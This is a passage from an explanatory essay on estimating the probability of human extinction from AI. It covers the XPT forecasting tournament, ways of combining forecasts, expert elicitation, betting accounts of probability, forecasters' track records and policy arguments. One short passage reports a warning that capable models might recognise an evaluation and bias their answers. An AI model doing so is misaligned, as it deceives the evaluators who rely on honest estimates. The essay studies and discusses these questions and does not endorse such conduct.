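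It seems unlikely that many of these people had a stable probability in mind. Percentages may make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, so that someone who means "very unlikely" writes 1% or 2%. Alternatively, the examples of rare events may have pulled the answers down. We cannot tell from the follow-up which mattered more, because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing the missing combinations, such as percentages with rare examples and odds with common ones. The lower answer is not necessarily better, since someone who has just read about a newborn's chance of becoming president may give extinction a similar probability for no good reason.

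The institute tried the second format only on the public. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect far smaller than the public's factor of 750,000 would still matter, because the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of only about eight on the probability of extinction by 2100.

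### Four months of discussion

The XPT was meant to test whether better conditions would produce better estimates and more agreement. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range forecasting questions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The organisers recruited partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's online forum. Members of the movement try to do as much good as possible with limited resources and pay a lot of attention to existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' estimates may partly reflect that community's views.

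Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they considered the arguments of another team. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The organisers could not wait for outcomes after 2030, so they scored those forecasts with reciprocal scoring, the subject of *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Each participant also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and closer predictions scored better. The organisers hoped that people who understand others' judgements well would also forecast events more accurately.

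Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported these medians for AI. "Extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
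| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts and superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, on the nearest date, for which the experts' figure for extinction was 200 times higher. Estimates varied even more within the groups. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some people answered exactly zero. All but two of the AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

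Some of the gap could come from different expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transforms society as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Only some participants answered. Among them, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six. It fell further when the deadline moved to 2200, with medians of 3% for the superforecasters and 7% for the experts. The questions did not define extinction, but the answers suggest that the groups disagreed about what AI would do as well as when it would arrive.

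Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This pattern might come from a general sense of how fragile the world is, or from how each person tends to use small numbers. Specific knowledge of AI cannot easily explain it.

The discussions changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that people strongly concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and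 overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts for AI would be.

The second finding seems the stronger evidence, because the organisers could check that it was a mistake. The first has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come from systems much more capable than those of 2022 would naturally agree with sceptics about the next two years and disagree with them about 2100.

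Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more practical explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. That person's team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames, and one early forecast on pandemics had taken 90 minutes. Another had wanted to arrange calls because written comments seemed a poor way to examine such complicated disagreements. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that money and written argument are not enough to produce agreement, but weaker evidence about what a small group could achieve in person. The Harvard audience changed their estimates after an hour of live conversation, but mostly towards the speaker's view, and nobody knows whether the new estimates were more accurate.

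People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower figures. In the best-scoring fifth of each group, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. This may not be a good reason to prefer the low estimates. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasting with each other, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity with their colleagues more than insight into AI.

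### Combining the answers

When experts disagree this much, the method of averaging can change the result by an order of magnitude. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The table shows three ways of combining their forecasts, and how each result changes if one expert takes a more extreme view.

| Method | Original five | Highest becomes 90% | Lowest becomes 1 in 100 billion |
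|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 20.2% | 12.2% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. The geometric mean of odds can depend heavily on the lowest, and a single answer of zero makes it zero, which would have been a problem in the XPT. The median is unaffected by how extreme the outer forecasts are, which is partly why it is a sensible way to describe a group, but it can also hide how widely the forecasts vary. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%, yet Field notes that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

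Which average to use depends on how one interprets the experts' disagreement. Someone who considers each of the five experts equally likely to have the right probability should use the arithmetic mean, for the same reason as with Bates's simulated forecasts. Someone who thinks the 50% came from a person who uses numbers loosely has good reason not to let it dominate the average. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on XPT questions with known outcomes, taking the median improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This supports trusting a group over one of its members, but it doesn't show that the median is the best average for an event as unlikely as extinction.

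Readers can also mistake a precise estimate of the median for a confident forecast. The institute's 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk by 2100 were quite narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. These intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median forecast and don't include the forecasters' own uncertainty. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). Among other things, the evaluators wanted further statistical measures and inference.

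### Structured elicitation in AI risk models

Beard, Rowe and Fox called for structured elicitation before most of this work appeared. One of the older forms is Delphi, in which experts answer in rounds, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a modified version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

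Murray and colleagues, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks. They split an attack into steps and ask experts a narrow question about each. For example, how likely is a criminal group with access to an AI model to be able to develop a certain type of malware, if a given programming task is the hardest the model can reliably do? Before answering, the experts receive base rates and incident reports and practise estimating probabilities. Superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

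When the researchers combine the results, they draw all the values for one simulated run from the same expert. This preserves the links between each expert's beliefs, which Bates's simulation did not do. To test whether a reviewer would accept whatever numbers he was given, the researchers also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past incidents to compare against.

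With this procedure, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 specialists, describe such people as very scarce. Participants thought that superforecasters might replace some of them, but doubted whether this would work for highly technical questions, such as how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues also observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. This is a serious obstacle to using IDEA to estimate the probability of extinction, because discussion can expose weak reasoning but cannot make up for the lack of past cases.

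Murray and colleagues have experimented with using language models in place of human experts. They prompted a model to give an estimate as each of five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, then took the arithmetic mean. The estimates rose sensibly with task difficulty and agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. This is limited reassurance, since the two human groups' estimates differed. Five roles played by one model are also much less independent than five people, so a narrow spread among their estimates would be little evidence that they are accurate.

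Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, because the system that estimates the risk is of the same kind as the system that may cause it. They warn that more capable models might recognise an evaluation and bias their answers. Policymakers may also be less willing to accept a figure from a model than one from a named expert. Good results in forecasting tests would not fully answer these doubts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many test questions come from platforms where people have already posted forecasts, so a model that matches human accuracy may be copying those forecasts. The same could easily happen with existential risk. The figures from Ord, Carlsmith and the XPT are all online, and a model trained on them might repeat them while answering as five different experts.

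## Judging a probability that no outcome can test

A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain can count how many of those days were wet. A forecast of a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100 can't be checked this way because it concerns a single event, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Survival would also provide little evidence, favouring a forecast of 0.001% over one of 3% by a factor of only about 1.03.

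### Bets that nobody can collect

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the standard account of subjective probability, which measures belief by betting. If you would pay at most 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 30%. They also argued that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money for certain. For example, a person who values a ticket on rain at 60p and a ticket on no rain at 60p will pay £1.20 for a pair that always returns £1. This argument rules out inconsistent beliefs but doesn't determine which consistent belief to hold, so a person can put the probability of extinction at 0.001% or at 40% without exposing themselves to a sure loss.

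Nobody can collect on a bet on extinction, so a ticket that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is sure that it will. The price they would pay for it therefore doesn't measure their belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make the general point that a bet on an unverifiable event cannot elicit a person's probability for it, and treat this as a sign that the betting account of probability is incomplete.

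Two people can partly get around the problem if the doubter pays the pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humanity survives. Such a bet might reveal something about a person who expects the world to end within a few years. But for someone who puts the risk at 3% by 2100, that risk would raise the fair repayment by only about 3%, much less than the uncertainty about interest rates over that time.

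A probability of extinction can have a meaning even without a bet that pays out. Someone who says 3% thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 3 red balls and 97 white ones. Other people can disagree with that estimate or use it in a decision, but the comparison gives them no way to find out whether it is right.

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or measure them from a long record, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. Roulette involves risk in this sense, while extinction by AI involves uncertainty. Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reply that people have to act under uncertainty too, and that their choices imply a probability whether or not they state it. But a single probability does not show how much evidence supports it.

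Some philosophers and statisticians represent beliefs with ranges of probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys this approach. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is 30%, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 70%.

A range reflects what most people know about extinction better than a single probability does, but it is harder to use. Someone still has to choose its ends, and new evidence may not narrow it. If a person starts with a range of 0.01% to 10% and sees evidence ten times as likely if the danger is real, the range becomes roughly 0.1% to 53%. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 1%. Both ranges include values above and below 1%, so neither settles whether to buy it. The person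 needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst value in the range, and the decision then depends entirely on how they chose the top end.

### What the forecasting records show

A good record on other questions might be a reason to trust someone's estimate. The XPT offered a chance to check this, because the same people forecast both the next few years and the next century. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that September.

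Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. This makes it hard to learn about extinction from the same record, because a rule that predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero and will score well as long as anyone is alive to check it.

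AI's performance badly surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had given to its actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
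| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate, so their accuracy on AI doesn't show that they understand technology better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters' median had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

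The institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their views on long-range risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The sample is small, at thirty-eight questions, and more will resolve in 2030, but so far the results give no reason to trust people with high estimates of extinction risk over people with low ones, or the reverse. Evidence from elsewhere is thin too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is it so much to ask*, cites a literature review that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short ranges also do so over long ones.

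AI progress also surprised forecasters outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. The machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate it.

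Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of predictions and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected it to take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

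Todd's review is informal, and many of the misses have a common cause. In early 2025 forecasters did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and those who assumed it would slow were wrong about one benchmark after another. Others expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario *AI 2027*, which they had helped to write, and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75%.

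### From capabilities to extinction

People who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. That risk also depends on whether powerful systems pursue dangerous goals, whether people can contain them and what governments do, and benchmark scores measure none of these. Faster progress makes such systems more likely to arrive this century and leaves less time to prepare, but most of the disagreement in the XPT remained when participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070.

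Todd's results illustrate how loosely AI capabilities and their consequences can be connected. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, even though the models became far more capable than they expected. Similarly, Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's admired *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. If politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, as Nardo argues, a good record of forecasting benchmark results is weaker support for a probability of catastrophe than it looks.

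The misses are still some evidence. A person who has been surprised in the same direction for four years should be less sure of their other beliefs about AI, including those that made extinction seem remote. How much this should raise their estimate is also a matter of judgement, because the record doesn't determine it.

Forecasters have begun to look for outcomes closer to the one they care about. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Researchers can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens, but they would then have to extrapolate from thousands of deaths to hundreds of millions, with the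 same difficulties as in the case of terrorism.

Another approach is to test forecasters in a simulated world that can be replayed. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to see the whole spread of outcomes and compare a forecast with the true frequency. Nobody yet knows how well skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world. Alexander notes that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating AI.

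### How many forecasts it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if these problems went away, a track record would be no help, because it would barely show whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events. Their argument depends on how scoring rules work. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better.

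Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one in a million risk as 1%. G's answers are wrong on only one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. F's average advantage is therefore only on the order of 0.01² for the logarithmic score and 0.01³ for the Brier score, while luck makes each forecaster's score vary a great deal from question to question. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for a 95% chance of seeing F ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

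These numbers are enormous because they are based on the assumption that F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck lies in which questions each gets. In a tournament, they would normally answer the same questions and give identical answers on 99% of them, so that luck would cancel out.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this second case, but the calculation is short. Let *p* be the true probability of an event and ε be G's minimum of 0.01. When *p* is below ε, F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is:

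p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

The average of this over all questions, including the 99% where it is zero, is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about 0.000025 per question. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error, which gives:

N ≈ 1.645² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The true figure is nearer 140,000, because F occasionally takes a large loss when a very unlikely event happens, which makes the distribution lopsided. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score. So roughly 100,000 shared questions would serve as well as a hundred million or a trillion separate ones.

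Even that overstates the difficulty, since only about one in a hundred of those questions has a true probability below 1% and the rest contribute nothing. An organiser who asked only about rare events would need between 1,000 and 1,500 questions, many more than the XPT had, but forecasting platforms could ask that many. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If G's minimum were one in 100,000 and every question concerned an event rarer than that, the organiser would need about a million questions.

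Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggeration of rare risks is undetectable in general, because a thousand questions on bank failures, earthquakes and coups could reveal that a forecaster gives every event a probability of at least 1%. Their argument is stronger for extinction, since a forecaster who does well on those questions may still have the wrong probability for extinction from AI. They compare this to someone with an excellent record of calling elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is no reason to expect skill at predicting alien landings.

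### Numbers as grounds for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these estimates. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden the people and companies who use them. If the only reason for the ban is that forecasters chose 5% over 0.05% and cannot say why, citizens have no reasoning to evaluate.

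Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, high estimates can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. All of this is plausible, but other pressures could lower the estimates. For example, people who expect disaster tend to avoid careers in building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave such pressures aside because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for making policy, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

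Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that incentives push forecasts up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero for an event that happens, and they infer that an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of their range. But the best answer under this rule is the mean of the range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The mean may look too high compared with the median, but it is the correct probability for a single event, as with Bates's simulated forecasts.

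Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander's defense, in principle, of assigning probabilities to unique events, but they argue that these particular estimates are unreliable and lack justification. Defenders of forecasting answer that officials will form a view of the danger anyway, and that words such as "unlikely" or "negligible" hide disagreements that numbers would expose. For example, one listener may take "very unlikely" to mean 10%, while another takes it to mean one in a million.

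Giving a number also makes forecasters accountable. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while commentators were calling an attack improbable or possible. The invasion began on 24 February, and anyone can now see who took the danger seriously and when. This is a good argument for recording forecasts of AI progress and of warning signs that might precede a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting milestones of this kind. The argument is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can ever hold those forecasters to account.

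A more damaging reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that a particular policy would raise it. Readers made this point in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which rejects restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and adds that they would probably increase existential risk. The advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible has the same weakness, because a government could just as reasonably ask which policies would still look adequate if the risk were 10%.

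One reader added that policymakers mostly need to know how much an intervention would change the risk. Asteroid risk has a clear baseline, in which nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI risk doesn't, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them, and a forecaster cannot easily imagine AI development without that effort. A single p(doom) also leaves out the effect of an intervention. Two officials who agree on 5% might disagree about whether a licensing law would lower it to 4% or raise it to 6%.

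In *Science and speculation*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes a position between the two sides. She compares science to a court that excludes some good evidence because looser rules would invite abuse, and she fears that governments with lower standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But strict standards are slow. The first IPCC report came out 94 years after Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

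Cotra thinks that such a delay could be fatal with AI. Her example is a randomised trial that found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to study the tools of late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI. She still hopes that researchers can reach a consensus in time by building up tests of actual models and seeing whose predictions hold. If they do, policy would depend less on anyone's overall probability of extinction and more on evidence that sceptics can inspect.

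### How cheap is one per cent?

Some writers think the exact probability hardly matters, because the stakes are so high that even a small probability justifies a great deal of effort. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to a common version of this argument, in which people answer doubts about a claim by giving it a modest probability, such as 1%, and arguing that the stakes are high enough for even that to justify action.

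His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on it. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this one would add only one more. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will drop to one in 100,000 per century after this one. If it does, survivors could expect about 100,000 more centuries, so that 1% chance alone would make removing this century's 20% risk worth roughly 0.2 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 200 centuries, which is nearly all of its value.

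Thorstad replies that the 1% needs an argument. The hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is startlingly high today, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Anyone can invent other scenarios with huge stakes, such as Thorstad's "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such scenarios exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot all be 1%. He also warns that repeated 1% assumptions compound. Someone who makes one for the time of perils, another for the size of the future population and a third for a disputed moral theory has reduced the value to a millionth of the original.

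Richard Yetter Chappell, whose writing Thorstad had quoted, answered in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and had used 1% only as an illustration. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive and the hypothesis probably false. Chappell argued that a claim can be probably false and still dominate a decision, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. He also denied that the carols are remotely as credible as the time of perils.

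Chappell is right about the logic but, as Thorstad correctly argues, that logic doesn't determine the probability. In the example above, a probability of 1% makes the hypothesis worth 200 centuries, while 10⁻¹⁵ makes it worth less than a second. To choose between these probabilities, one has to argue about how technology, government and human conflict are likely to develop over the next few centuries.
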